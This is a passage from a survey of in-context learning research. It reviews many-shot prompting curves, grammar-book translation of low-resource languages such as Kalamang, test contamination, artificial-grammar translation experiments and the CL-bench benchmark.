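At 64,000 tokens, all twelve models scored within 2.5 points of their best on similar-sample tasks, but many models' scores dropped by 16,000 tokens on all-sample tasks. Mistral Nemo lost almost six points between 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 70B repeated itself in loops and made arithmetic mistakes it had avoided in shorter prompts. Zou and colleagues suspect that its developers had fine-tuned it on too few texts of that length.

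A ratio near 1 means that similar examples are no more useful than dissimilar ones. This is also true if the examples hardly matter, so the ratio can't establish that the model learns from all of them, which the name "all-sample learning" implies. Llama 3.1 70B gained only three points on these tasks between 1,000 and 16,000 tokens. When Zou and colleagues filled prompts with repeated examples instead of new ones, results on some of the tasks were about the same. The reverse-order rule in the records program would also give a ratio near 1, but for another reason. Every sealed batch in the log follows the rule, so the agent could still work it out if any tenth of the batches were removed.

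### The learning curve and its floor

Error usually falls quickly over the first examples and slowly after that. A common description is a power law with a floor:

error(n) = floor + A·n^(−a)

Here n is the number of examples, A sets the size of the error that examples can remove, and a sets how fast it shrinks. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) found that, within certain ranges, a power law approximates the error of trained networks as their training data increase. *LLMs learn governing principles of dynamical systems* (2024) fitted the same kind of curve to the error of LLaMA-13b, with its weights fixed, as its prompt grew.

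Suppose A = 0.5 and a = 0.3. The reducible part of the error is then about 0.25 at 10 examples, 0.13 at 100 and 0.06 at 1,000. Each tenfold increase halves it, so the 900 examples added between 100 and 1,000 remove only half as much error as the 90 added between 10 and 100.

If the floor is zero, enough examples would remove all the error. If it is 0.1, accuracy in this case is 65% at 10 examples, 77% at 100 and 84% at 1,000, and it can approach 90% but never pass it. Some floors come from the data, for instance when people labelled the test questions inconsistently or the inputs lack the information needed to answer. Others come from the way a model uses its examples. One can tell them apart by giving the same examples to a different learner.

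Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MachineLearningLM*, made such a comparison on 32 datasets in which a model must classify the rows of a table. They left out the column names, so that the models had to rely mainly on the examples. A random forest, a standard method that combines the votes of many decision trees, learned from the same number of examples. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Examples | Random forest | GPT-5 mini | o3-mini | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B after meta-training |
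|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 59.1 | 57.8 | 57.0 | 51.8 | 58.4 |
| 64 | 71.4 | 60.4 | 59.6 | 57.2 | 70.0 |
| 512 | 77.7 | 62.5 | 58.8 | 60.1 | 75.3 |

With eight examples, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini nearly matched the random forest, but with 512 it was 15 points behind. The random forest's higher score shows that the examples contained information GPT-5 mini did not use, so its nearly flat curve was due to the model and not the data.

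Training can move this limit. The last column shows a model that Dong and colleagues meta-trained, meaning they trained it on many different tasks so that it would become better at learning a new one from its context. They used about 3 million artificial table problems and none of the test datasets. The model has only 7 billion weights, but its curve rose almost as steeply as the random forest's.

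*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) uses the Bayesian account of in-context learning to derive a different curve. This curve fits about as well as earlier scaling laws, and its parameters represent meaningful quantities, such as the prior probability of each task and how efficiently the model learns from each example. The law also predicted when examples would bring back behaviour that safety training had suppressed.

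Neither law describes a curve that turns downward, but Llama 3.1 70B's scores fall at 128,000 tokens, and *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) reports a sharp drop beyond 900 examples, even in the larger models it tested.

### What newer models have changed

The main findings of 2024 still hold for classification. In *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting*, Upasani, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on Banking-77 rose until the prompt held 50 to 70 examples per label, or 3,850 to 5,390 in all. Tasks with few labels need far fewer examples. In *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a study of detecting illicit advertising, accuracy levelled off after 16 to 32 examples with two labels but was still improving at 128 with many labels.

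Upasani and colleagues disagree with Bertsch and colleagues about how to select examples. In their tests, similar examples worked best in short prompts, but random ones did better in long prompts. They suggest that a large set of similar examples is too repetitive. The order of the examples still shifted accuracy by 2 to 3 points.

Strong models tend to level off early on easy tasks. Bertsch and colleagues saw this in 2024 when they gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B between 50 and 3,000 examples from Clinic-150. Part of the early gain came from learning which labels were valid. In translation, where the examples are sentence pairs, *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (2026) found that gains level off after about 16,000 to 65,000 tokens, far less than a 1-million-token context window.

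Several of the 2024 findings do not hold for reasoning tasks. Chung and colleagues gave models up to 128 worked solutions to mathematics problems or detective stories. Models that answer directly, such as Llama 3.3 70B, often got worse with more examples. Models trained to reason at length before they answer, such as DeepSeek-R1, improved. Qwen3 14B's score rose from 66.2% with 16 geometry examples to 73.1% with 128, and it wrote 24% less reasoning per question.

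Choosing examples by their similarity to the test question did not help on these tasks, and the most similar examples even gave worse results than the least similar. Two questions about triangles can look alike and still need different methods. The order of the examples also mattered more as their number grew, so Chung and colleagues arranged them to make the subject matter change gradually. This raised the geometry score of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 75.4% to 80.8% with 64 examples, but the benefit almost disappeared with 128. Without this ordering, GPT-5.2 did no better on geometry with 128 examples than with 16, though it gained five points on the detective stories.

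Chung and colleagues argue that reasoning models learn procedures from the solutions in the examples. To test this, they kept every question and final answer but replaced all the solutions with a copy of the first one. With 16 examples, this made little difference. With 128, Qwen3 14B scored 70.6% instead of 73.1%, and Qwen3 8B scored 65.8% instead of 67.0%. The correct solutions therefore helped, but without them the larger model still kept about half of its gain from extra examples, and the smaller model kept nearly nine tenths.

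Examples can also lower accuracy, and a prompt that helps one model may hurt another. In *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave small recent models three randomly chosen worked solutions before each problem in MATH500, a mathematics test. Compared with a plain instruction to solve the problem step by step, the solutions raised Gemma 4's accuracy from 67.7% to 77.9% but lowered Ministral 3's from 87.5% to 68.1%.

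A model does not always need the examples themselves. *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (2025) condensed a set of examples into a short written summary for GPT-4.1. The model performed at least as well with the summary as with the full set.

### Training with examples in the context

Developers can also combine fine-tuning with in-context learning by training a model on prompts that contain examples. In ordinary fine-tuning, the model receives an input x and learns to produce the answer y. Here it also receives a context C of other solved examples, and training raises p(y | C, x) instead of p(y | x). After training, developers still include examples with each question.

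Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, compared the approaches on 23 difficult language and reasoning tasks, usually with 150 examples per task. Google's Gemma 2 27B scored 64.2% with examples in the context alone, 72.6% with ordinary fine-tuning and 81.8% with the combination. The combination also needed less data. In one test, the model had to go through a string of 20 binary digits and track whether the number of ones so far was even or odd. With examples in the context alone, it scored under 2%, even with 300 of them. Ordinary fine-tuning needed about 100 examples to reach 100%, and the combination needed about 30.

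These gains came with short contexts. In a smaller set of tasks, the first example brought most of the benefit, and accuracy stopped improving after about five examples.

Fine-tuning can also damage a model's ability to learn from context. In a mathematical analysis of linear attention, Lee, Sohn and Lee (*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning*, 2026) found that this can happen when fine-tuning changes all the attention matrices, but that changing only the value matrix preserves the ability. They also found that training on prompts with examples improves in-context learning mainly for the trained task and weakens it for others.

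The choice of examples during training also matters. In *Contrast Matters*, Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) trained four open models with 1 to 8 billion weights on translation, and also tested database queries and the conversion of requests into formal commands. When the training contexts held random examples, the models learned to rely on their weights and gradually lost the ability to use the context. When given a near-copy of the test question with its correct answer, they did worse than models that had never trained with examples.

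Training contexts full of similar examples had the opposite effect. The models still used the context, but they learned less of the task in their weights, did worse when no close match was available, and were slightly more likely to copy. To measure copying, Malu and colleagues put a paraphrase of the test question in the context and then shuffled the answers so that every question had a wrong one. A model that matches questions should output the answer attached to the paraphrase, while one that copies blindly may output any of the others. The models trained on similar examples produced text from those other answers more often.

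Malu and colleagues' remedy was to train models on a mix of contexts. Some contexts held only random examples, some only similar ones, and some a single similar example among random ones. They also added paraphrases of the question, paired with its correct answer, to some contexts. Models trained on this mixture used close matches when they had them and stayed competitive when they didn't. The experiments used at most five examples per context, and the researchers leave open how the three training methods would compare when given hundreds.

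## Translating an unseen language from a grammar book

A grammar book combines written rules about a language with example sentences and their translations. If a model's training data contained very little of the language, its translations with the book in context indicate how much it can learn from the book. Researchers can also remove the rules or the examples and see which removal lowers the translation score more.

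Most of this research uses Kalamang, a Papuan language with about 130 speakers. Most of them live on the largest of the Karas Islands, off the coast of Indonesian Papua. The web contains almost no Kalamang, but the linguist Eline Visser published a dictionary in 2020 and a grammar of about 500 pages in 2022.

### The Kalamang test

In 2023 Garrett Tanzer, Visser and colleagues built a test called Machine Translation from One Book around these materials. It has 50 sentences to translate from English into Kalamang and 50 from Kalamang into English. The model's context can include the grammar, a word list and 375 parallel sentences (sentences paired with their translations), according to the count in *Cartridges* (2025).

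The test's score, chrF, measures how many character sequences a translation shares with a reference translation, from 0 to 100. Many later studies use chrF++, which also counts words and word pairs and so depends more on word order. Both scores give partial credit for a word with the wrong ending but very little for a synonym. *Understanding In-Context Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages* (Pei, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Manchu, a nearly extinct language of northeast China. The reference was "From there onwards beasts were plentiful." A model wrote "From this point forward, wild animals are abundant" and scored only 24.

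One of the Kalamang book's examples gives an idea of what a translator has to work out:

| Kalamang | ma | sontum | leng-et=at | merengguen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gloss | he or she | person | village + "-er" + object marker | gather |

The gloss gives the meaning of each part of each word. The ending *-et* turns *leng*, "village", into *lenget*, "villager". The ending *-at* marks the object and attaches to the last word of the object phrase, here *sontum lengetat*, the people being gathered. The verb comes last. Word for word, the sentence is "he person villager gather", and Visser translates it as "He gathered the village people."

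Visser explains these endings in prose just before the example, but a translator can translate a lot without the explanation. The book also contains *Bal se sorat koraru*, "The dog has bitten the fish", in which *sorat* is *sor*, "fish", with the object ending. Replacing *sor* with *lenget* gives *Bal se lengetat koraru*, which should mean "The dog has bitten the villager". The translator needs only a similar sentence and the word for "villager", and knowing the rule about objects doesn't help if they can't find that word.

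### The comparison with a person

*Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025) recounts the results that made the test well known. In the original study, the best model scored 45.8 chrF when translating into Kalamang, with only parts of the book in its context because the whole book did not fit. A linguist who did the same task scored 57.0. In 2024 Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 59.1 with the entire grammar in its context window of 1 million tokens. A model with fixed weights had apparently learned to translate a new language about as well as a person with the same materials.

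This comparison is weak evidence. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* that 50 short, easy sentences are too few for broad conclusions, and that the person may have learned from the test sentences while working through them. Google also used human ratings, but the rater was not fluent in Kalamang and had written some of the translations being compared. The 2.1-point gap could also be due to chance, since Shaw and colleagues estimated a standard deviation of about 3 points for the best scores of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the test.

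Even an accurate comparison would not show which parts of the book the model learned from. The book contains over a thousand translated sentences as well as explanations of the grammar, and Google's experiment did not test the two separately.

### Rules and examples apart

Aycock and colleagues separated the book's explanations from its example sentences and word pairs by hand. The explanations made up about four fifths of the text. They gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper model than Gemini 1.5 Pro, and tested it on all 100 sentences in both directions. The table gives chrF++ scores. "Words covered" is the share of distinct Kalamang words in the correct answers that appear anywhere in the prompt. The extra pairs are the few hundred parallel sentences that come with the test.

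| Material in the context | Into Kalamang | Kalamang words covered | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.0 | 0% | 12.7 |
| Explanations | 22.6 | 35.0% | 27.5 |
| The book's sentences | 30.8 | 41.4% | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 45.7% | 34.4 |
| The book's sentences, word list and extra pairs | 40.7 | 75.1% | 46.6 |
| Whole book, word list and extra pairs | 43.7 | 71.7% | 46.1 |

For scale, Gemini scored 67.1 when it translated the same sentences into English from German.

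When translating into English, Gemini did as well with only the book's example sentences as with the whole book. The explanations alone still doubled the score it got without the book, but this doesn't prove that it applied the rules, because the explanations also contain some vocabulary. For example, a passage about word endings gives the meanings of *leng* and *lenget*.

Into Kalamang, the whole book beat its sentences by 3.6 points. Aycock and colleagues argue that vocabulary explains this gap too. They fitted a straight line to the scores and word coverage of 17 different prompts, and coverage accounted for 84% of the variation into Kalamang. The published figures give approximately this line:

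score = 14.4 + 0.37 × coverage in percent

The whole book covers 4.3 percentage points more of the vocabulary than its sentences do, so the line predicts an advantage of 0.37 × 4.3 = 1.6 points. That leaves 2 points unexplained, but scores typically lie about 4 points from the line. The analysis therefore gives no sign that the explanations help, though it could miss a small benefit.

The corresponding line for translation into English fits slightly better, and coverage explains 87% of the variation. This result is harder to interpret because coverage in that direction counts English words, which Gemini had already learned. Coverage is probably a proxy for something else here, such as the amount of translated Kalamang in the prompt.

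Coverage doesn't explain all the differences in score. In the last two rows of the table, the whole book covers fewer Kalamang words than the sentences but scores 3 points higher, probably because the book's sentences come with glosses. The researchers had removed the glosses from the list of sentences used in the other prompt. When they gave Gemini only that list, it scored 26.6 translating into Kalamang. With the glosses restored, it scored 33.7, within a point of its score with the whole book.

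The choice of sentences mattered even more. When software picked five sentences from the same list for each word to translate, Gemini scored 38.9. These prompts averaged about 850 words, compared with almost 100,000 for the book. This fits Bertsch and colleagues' results for classification.

One translation shows how the book can mislead. Gemini translated *Ma kaleuna ning*, "He has a kidney disease", as "He is sick" when given only the book's sentences and as "He/She is not sick" when given the whole book. The Kalamang pronoun *ma* can mean either "he" or "she", and a grammarian would write it as "He/She", but the "not" was wrong.

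Aycock and colleagues also fine-tuned NLLB, a translation model from Meta with only 1.3 billion weights, on the book's roughly 1,200 sentences. The training took an hour on a single graphics processor. The tuned model scored 34.2 when translating into Kalamang, against 26.6 for Gemini with the same sentences in its context. Gemini scored higher when translating into English, with 33.1 against 28.6. The first comparison overstates the advantage of fine-tuning, because Gemini reached 38.9 into Kalamang when software picked the relevant sentences from the same list.

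### Tasks where grammar helped

A model might learn the rules even if they help it little in translation. To test this, Aycock and colleagues gave Gemini two tasks that depend more directly on grammar. The first was to tell a real Kalamang sentence from a copy with some or all of its words reordered. The second was to write the gloss for a sentence whose words were already divided into their parts.

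The researchers also tried replacing the book's explanations with a prompt made from database entries for Kalamang and English, with a short description of each feature. Linguists maintain these databases to record standard facts about languages, such as whether a language has definite articles or where the verb goes.

Together with the book's sentences, this prompt gave the best overall results on word order, up to 3 percentage points above the sentences alone and 8 above the whole book. In glossing, Gemini got the following shares of word parts right:

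| Material in the context | Word parts glossed correctly |
|---|---|
| Explanations | 21.0% |
| Whole book | 40.1% |
| The book's sentences | 45.4% |
| The book's sentences and the database facts | 46.1% |

The best system trained specifically for glossing scored 45.2%. Aycock and colleagues conclude that language models can use grammatical information if it is in the right form and suits the task. The word-order results support this better than the glossing results, where the database facts added less than a point on a test of 97 sentences. On both tasks, the book's explanations did not improve on its example sentences.

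### Other languages

The Kalamang result came from one language and a tiny test set, so it needed to be repeated in other languages. Aycock and colleagues tested Nepali and Guarani, with 1,012 test sentences for each. Hus and Anastasopoulos (2024), in *Back to School*, tested GPT-4 Turbo on 16 languages, including Kalamang. Pei and colleagues tested several models on Manchu. Shaw and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on Kanuri, which has nearly 10 million speakers, mostly around Lake Chad, but little text online.

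The table compares scores before and after the researchers added a grammar. In every study except the one on Nepali and Guarani, the model also received a word list or dictionary with the sentences. The scores for Manchu and Kanuri are chrF, and the others are chrF++.

| Translation | Nothing | Sentences | With grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Nepali | 42.5 | 42.5 | 42.6 |
| English to Guarani | 26.6 | 25.8 | 22.2 |
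| Guarani to English | 41.3 | 41.8 | 38.7 |
| English to 16 languages, average | 19.2 | 30.3 | 26.7 |
| 16 languages to English, average | 34.1 | 35.7 | 37.5 |
| Manchu to English (GPT-4o) | 21.9 | 33.7 | 33.8 |
| English to Kanuri, general sentences | 13.6 | 19.2 | 17.7 |
| English to Kanuri, humanitarian sentences | 16.0 | 24.3 | 23.4 |

Gemini already knew some Nepali and Guarani, and even the sentences hardly helped it translate them. The Guarani grammar made its translations worse. Such languages are a poor test of learning from context, because the model can do much of the task without the material.

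The clearest case for grammars in Hus and Anastasopoulos's study comes from translation into English. The grammar raised the score for Natugu, a language of the Solomon Islands, from 9.9 to 23.7, and for Kalamang from 27.6 to 34.8. In translation from English, it lowered the Kalamang score from 41.9 to 37.3, and words and sentences without the grammar gave the best results for 12 of the 16 languages. Hus and Anastasopoulos suggest that grammars are most useful for languages with fewer than 1,000 parallel sentences. However, they did not remove the example sentences from the books, so the gains may come from those examples and not from the rules. Many of the books were also scans with errors and jumbled tables, which could have hidden a benefit.

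In the Manchu study, the dictionary appeared to help most. Dictionary entries raised GPT-4o's score by about 11 points, and ten similar sentences added one more point. Adding excerpts from two grammar books, chosen to match the features of each sentence, then made almost no difference. Pei and colleagues conclude that grammars hardly help, but their design favours that result. They added the grammar last, so it could supply only what the other materials had left out. Their dictionary also explained the suffixes, which carry much of Manchu grammar, and those explanations had already raised the score by a point.

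### Kanuri and a fairer human comparison

The Kanuri study was more careful about its material and its work with native speakers. The standard grammar, published in 1981, existed only on paper. Shaw and colleagues scanned it and corrected the text by hand, so this version could not have been in GPT-4.1's training data. They extracted 2,001 parallel sentences from it and wrote 2,000 new English sentences, which native speakers translated into Kanuri as references. They built half of the new sentences around dictionary words and half around terms from medicine and humanitarian aid.

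On both the general and humanitarian sets, the model did slightly better with the dictionary and sentences than with the dictionary and the full book, though the difference was clearer on the general set. The researchers had expected the grammar to help most with the humanitarian sentences, because these share less vocabulary with the book's examples.

A linguist with no significant knowledge of Kanuri translated 102 of the general sentences using the dictionary and grammar. The linguist analysed each English sentence, looked up the words, found the relevant sections of the grammar and revised the translation. The translations scored 19.3 chrF, almost the same as GPT-4.1's score with the dictionary and sentences.

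Native speakers then compared these translations with ones by other native speakers, without knowing who or what had produced them. To check the meaning, speakers translated the Kanuri back into English, and an English speaker compared the results with the original. On a scale where 100% means that the judges had no preference, the scores were as follows:

| Translator | Fluency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
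| GPT-4.1 with dictionary and full grammar | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1 with dictionary and sentences | 15% | 29% |
| Linguist with dictionary and full grammar | 12% | 27% |

The differences are within the margin of error, so the model matched a trained person, but both did badly. For example, one sentence advised keeping away from someone shouting in public. After GPT-4.1 translated it and it was translated back into English, it read "Whoever constantly investigates where meetings are being held should always be informed."

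GPT-4.1 scored far higher on Kalamang, at up to 58.2 chrF. The score on simple sentences from a Kanuri textbook was 32.6, which suggests that sentence difficulty explains part of the gap. A high score on the Kalamang test is therefore weak evidence that a model could handle a medical leaflet in a language it had learned from a book.

### Newer models and leaked test sentences

Scores from 2025 are close to Gemini 1.5 Pro's. GPT-4.1 scored 17.4 with no material, 44.7 with the grammar, 56.7 with parallel sentences and 58.2 with both. The last two scores differ by less than their uncertainty, so Aycock and colleagues' finding seems to hold for this later model.

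Meta's *Llama 4* page gives results for two models released in April 2025 (Willison, 2025). Both models did worse at translating into Kalamang with the full book than with half of it, even though the whole book fit in their context windows. Llama 4 Maverick's score fell from 54.0 to 50.8. The score of the smaller Scout model, which has a context window of 10 million tokens, fell from 42.2 to 39.7. Maverick's score for translating into English barely changed, from 46.4 with half the book to 46.7 with all of it.

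Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues trained small models to use such materials (*Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, 2026). They found that leaving out the grammar lowered scores for translation into Kalamang by 1.5 points, while leaving out the dictionary lowered them by 8.4. Laguna, Monteiro and colleagues used the Kalamang test to study compressed replacements for a long document (*Cartridges++*, 2026). Kalamang scores for the leading general models of 2026 are hard to find, so it is unclear how well they would do.

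Any such score could now reflect contamination, meaning that the model had seen the test in training. The test sentences have been online since November 2020 as examples in Visser's dictionary, and the grammar is also freely available, so recent models may well have been trained on both. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) warns that if a language has only one translated test set, contamination invalidates the only evidence of what a model can do in that language. Kalamang is close to having only one such test set.

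Aycock and colleagues argue that exposure did not affect their results, because Gemini translated very badly without the materials. An experiment in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation* (2025) supports their argument. The researchers inserted test sentences in Acehnese, Wolof and Yoruba into the training text of models with 1 and 8 billion weights. The training text otherwise contained nothing chosen for those languages. Even 100 copies barely changed the final scores of the 8-billion-weight model. At least at that size, a model apparently needs some knowledge of a language before leaked translations help much.

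Larger models may retain more, however, and a poor score without the book doesn't rule out memorisation. Golchin and colleagues found that examples in a prompt can help a model recall memorised text. A model might fail to translate a Kalamang sentence unaided, then recall the translation once the book supplies a few familiar words.

Detecting contamination from the outside is also unreliable. The FLORES collection supplied the test sentences for Nepali, Guarani and most of Hus and Anastasopoulos's languages. Earlier methods found signs of FLORES contamination in all seven models examined, but a newer method in *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* found them in only 1.2% of model-language combinations.

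The Manchu study used a better safeguard: it disguised the language. Pei and colleagues replaced each vowel with the next vowel in the alphabet and each consonant with the next consonant, so that *amban* became *encep*. They applied this cipher to the test sentences, the dictionary entries and the examples, but left the English unchanged. The materials were as informative as before, but anything the model remembered about Manchu spelling was of little use.

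Most models did only slightly worse on the disguised language, so most of their performance came from the context. DeepSeek-V3's performance dropped more, probably because its large Chinese training corpus included some Manchu. The same cipher would work on Kalamang's word list and parallel sentences. A grammar book is harder to disguise because its explanations mix the two languages, so Pei and colleagues left the grammar out of this experiment.

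### Grammar worked out for each sentence

A more recent study, *Reasoning over Grammar* (Pei, Liu and colleagues, 2026), does find that grammar helps substantially once someone has applied it to the sentence. The study used Xibe, a close relative of Manchu, and Chintang, a language of Nepal with about 5,000 speakers. Linguists have built collections of sentences in both languages, marking the form of every word and its relation to the others.

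The researchers compared two prompts for translation into English. Both included dictionary entries and the grammar rules that applied to the sentence. One listed the rules. The other used the linguists' markings to build a step-by-step analysis that combined words into phrases and phrases into the whole sentence, introducing each rule where it applied. The analysis left blanks for the meanings, which the model filled in as it went.

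The analysis raised the chrF score of Google's Gemma 4 31B from 31.6 to 36.5 on Chintang and from 35.9 to 37.4 on Xibe. Another model rated how well the translations preserved meaning, and the average rating for Chintang rose from 43 to 65 out of 100. Only the smallest of the six models had mixed results.

The analysis also identifies which words belong together, and part of the gain may come from this information. A list of rules does not provide it, so a translator with only a grammar book has to work it out. In the earlier Manchu study, asking GPT-4o to analyse each sentence before translating it slightly lowered its scores because the analyses contained mistakes.

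Training did not solve this problem. Pei and colleagues fine-tuned four of the smaller models to write the analyses themselves. The models learned the layout within a few hundred training steps, but often chose the wrong sense of a word or misjudged how words were related. Reinforcement learning that mainly rewarded accurate translations made little further difference.

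## Learning from written rules instead of examples

Grammar books are an awkward test of whether a model can follow rules. They mix explanations with examples, and most sentences have several good translations, so a correct translation can still score badly. Researchers can avoid both problems by inventing languages whose rules they know completely.

### Translation by an artificial grammar

Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026), in *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, used grammars in which every rule has two halves, one for each language. A small grammar of this kind for English and Japanese has five rules:

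- S → ⟨NP VP, NP VP⟩
- VP → ⟨VB NP, NP VB⟩
- NP → ⟨I, watashi wa⟩
- NP → ⟨the box, hako wo⟩
- VB → ⟨open, akemasu⟩

S stands for a sentence, NP for a noun phrase, VP for a verb phrase and VB for a verb. The VP rule puts the verb before its object in English and after it in Japanese. Applying the same rules in both languages turns "I open the box" into "watashi wa hako wo akemasu".

The researchers filled their grammars with invented words such as "rofxew", and gave each model a grammar and one sentence to translate, with no example translations. In the main experiment, translating a sentence moved its verb from the middle to the end. Each sentence had one correct translation, so the researchers could count exact matches. The table gives results for OpenAI's GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 mini, and the exact-match columns show the percentage of sentences each model translated exactly.

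| Rules in the grammar | GPT-5, exact match | GPT-5, chrF++ | GPT-5 mini, exact match | GPT-5 mini, chrF++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 96.7 | 99.8 | 97.5 | 99.7 |
| 837 | 91.2 | 99.2 | 57.5 | 94.0 |
| 4,037 | 75.0 | 97.0 | 8.3 | 65.3 |
| 8,037 | 48.7 | 90.9 | 1.3 | 44.3 |

Models can therefore translate from rules alone, which Aycock and colleagues' work on Kalamang had put in doubt. But these grammars are complete and unambiguous, and each word has one fixed counterpart. No grammar book is like that, so Petty and colleagues treat the models' scores as an upper limit.

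Most of the rules are dictionary entries. The 57-rule grammar printed in the paper has 26 rules for building phrases and 31 for words, and the larger grammars appear to add only words. The fall in accuracy therefore mostly reflects the difficulty of finding the right word among thousands. With 8,037 rules, GPT-5 failed on about 51% of sentences. It had the wrong set of words in 44% and the right words in the wrong order in only 7%. Its most common mistakes were choosing the wrong word from the target language, copying a word untranslated and leaving a word out.

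The smallest model in the series, GPT-5 nano, had the opposite problem. Given 57 rules, it found the right words for 80% of sentences but put them in the right order for only 5%. In a separate experiment with 46 rules, it translated 89% of sentences correctly when the two languages had the same word order, but 12% when the verb had to move to the end.

GPT-5 was also less accurate on longer sentences. Across all grammar sizes, it got 95.0% right at about 5 words and 73.4% right at about 36. A constant error rate of 0.93% per word would produce much the same drop, since 0.9907^5.5 is 95% and 0.9907^36.5 is 71%. At lengths in between, GPT-5 did 5 to 7 percentage points worse than this calculation predicts. Even so, much of the drop occurs because longer sentences have more words to get wrong.

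The trends are more reliable than the individual scores. GPT-5 scored 48.7% in one experiment and 21.2% in another, although both used about 8,000 rules and the same two word orders.

GPT-5 mini scored 44.3 on chrF++ with the largest grammar, although it translated almost no sentence correctly. This matters for interpreting the Kalamang results, because it shows that a score in the forties doesn't guarantee many correct sentences. The scales aren't equivalent, though, since real translations also lose points for harmless paraphrases.

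### Word endings, scripts and rare patterns

Petty and colleagues also made the rules more complicated. In some of their languages, the verb's ending depends on the subject, as in English "I walk" and "she walks". For example, "na lam" becomes "ni torik" with the subject "I", but "sa lam" becomes "su toro" with "he" or "she".

With the smallest grammar, GPT-5 translated 99.6% of sentences correctly when neither language had such endings. When only the target language had them, it scored 40.8%, although the researchers accepted any of the possible endings.

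The test itself may have caused part of this drop. GPT-5 scored only 40.0% when just the source language had endings, which should be easier because the translator can ignore them. In that condition, GPT-5 mini's scores were identical to GPT-5's at the four smallest grammar sizes. Two models of such different strength would be unlikely to match so closely unless something in the test sentences or the scoring caused many of the failures.

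Changing the target language's script affected scores even though the grammar stayed the same. With about 4,000 rules, GPT-5 scored 54.6% in Latin script, 43.8% in Cyrillic and 37.5% in Hebrew. When the Hebrew included vowel marks, the model scored zero at every grammar size. Petty and colleagues suggest that models have trouble producing character sequences that were rare in training, even when the prompt contains the exact words.

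GPT-5 did about as well when the target language used a common word order as when it put the object first and the subject last, a pattern found in fewer than 1% of the world's languages.

In *Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs*, Taguchi and Sproat (2025) found that models handled common patterns better than rare ones. They had models rewrite 45 English sentences to fit nine invented grammars. Eight were loosely based on languages such as Turkish and Welsh, and the ninth combined features that rarely occur together. In early trials, models struggled to apply a whole grammar at once, so the researchers had them change one feature at a time.

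The difference may come from how the two studies express their rules. Taguchi and Sproat's grammars name a feature, such as "ergative" case, which marks the subject of a verb that has an object. The model must have learned the term's meaning in training, and its training data probably covers common features more than rare ones. In the terms used earlier, naming a feature partly reminds the model of a skill. Petty and colleagues' grammars spell out every rearrangement, so they require less prior knowledge and come closer to teaching the model a skill.

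According to Šnajdr and colleagues, *Explicit Learning and the LLM in Machine Translation* (Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot, 2025) found that models have a measurable ability to learn invented languages from descriptions of their grammar. Fine-tuning on step-by-step reasoning greatly improved this ability, but the improvement carried over poorly to complex grammar.

### CL-bench

An agent in an unfamiliar workplace has to learn from manuals, policies and data, which are much messier than an artificial grammar. CL-bench tests this kind of learning with 500 contexts and 1,899 tasks, all written by specialists. Each context and its tasks took about 20 hours to write. The input for a task averages 10,400 tokens and can reach 65,000.

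One context is the documentation for an invented drone delivery system. The user asks for an urgent delivery of hazardous material in gusty wind and demands a function that skips the safety checks, which doesn't exist. The model should refuse to use it and write a safe procedure from the documented functions. Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused, but its procedure left out the compulsory airspace request, the drone's number and its destination. It failed because it met only two of the four criteria.

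Dou and colleagues tested ten models from 2025, which solved an average of 17.2% of the tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 did best with 23.7%, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with 21.1%. GPT-5.1 solved only 0.9% of a sample of 1,000 tasks when it wasn't given their contexts, so its successes almost always depended on them. The researchers didn't test people, so it is unclear how well a competent reader would do.

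These scores are a poor guide to the leading models of late 2026, for which CL-bench results are hard to find. LLM Stats' *CL-bench* page, which collects published scores, lists only one model, MiniMax M3 from the Chinese company MiniMax, at 20.5%. A newer version doesn't always score higher, as GPT-5.2 scored 18.1%, below its predecessor.

A follow-up test, *CL-bench Life* (2026), uses everyday material such as group chats, personal notes and exercise logs. GPT-5.4 did best of the ten models tested, solving 19.3% of the 405 tasks, and the average was 13.8%. In group chats, models often mixed up the participants. The two tests have different tasks, so comparing their scores doesn't show whether models improved.

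### Applying rules and discovering them

CL-bench divides its contexts into four categories. In three of them, the model mainly has to apply specialist knowledge, a system of rules, or a procedure that the context states outright. In the fourth, empirical discovery and simulation, it has to find laws in data or reason about a simulated environment. GPT-5.1 solved between 23.7% and 25.3% of the tasks in each of the first three categories, but 18.1% in the fourth. The average across all ten models was 11.8% in the fourth category, about 6 percentage points lower than in the others.

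Dou and colleagues conclude that models find it harder to infer rules than to apply them. That is plausible, but the comparison is confounded. Inputs in the fourth category average 16,700 tokens, compared with 8,300 to 12,200 in the others, and most models did worse with longer contexts. They solved 25–35% of tasks below 4,000 tokens but only 5–10% above 32,000. The category also includes simulations whose rules may be given in the context. And GPT-5.1 solved 31.1% of the tasks based on experimental data, well above its overall score.

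The difficulty of applying stated rules varied just as much. Every model solved more than 29% of the tasks when the context contained laws or regulations that read like a reference manual, but most solved fewer than 15% when it contained invented mathematical systems. Models also did worse at giving legal advice on a complicated case than at looking up and applying a particular provision.

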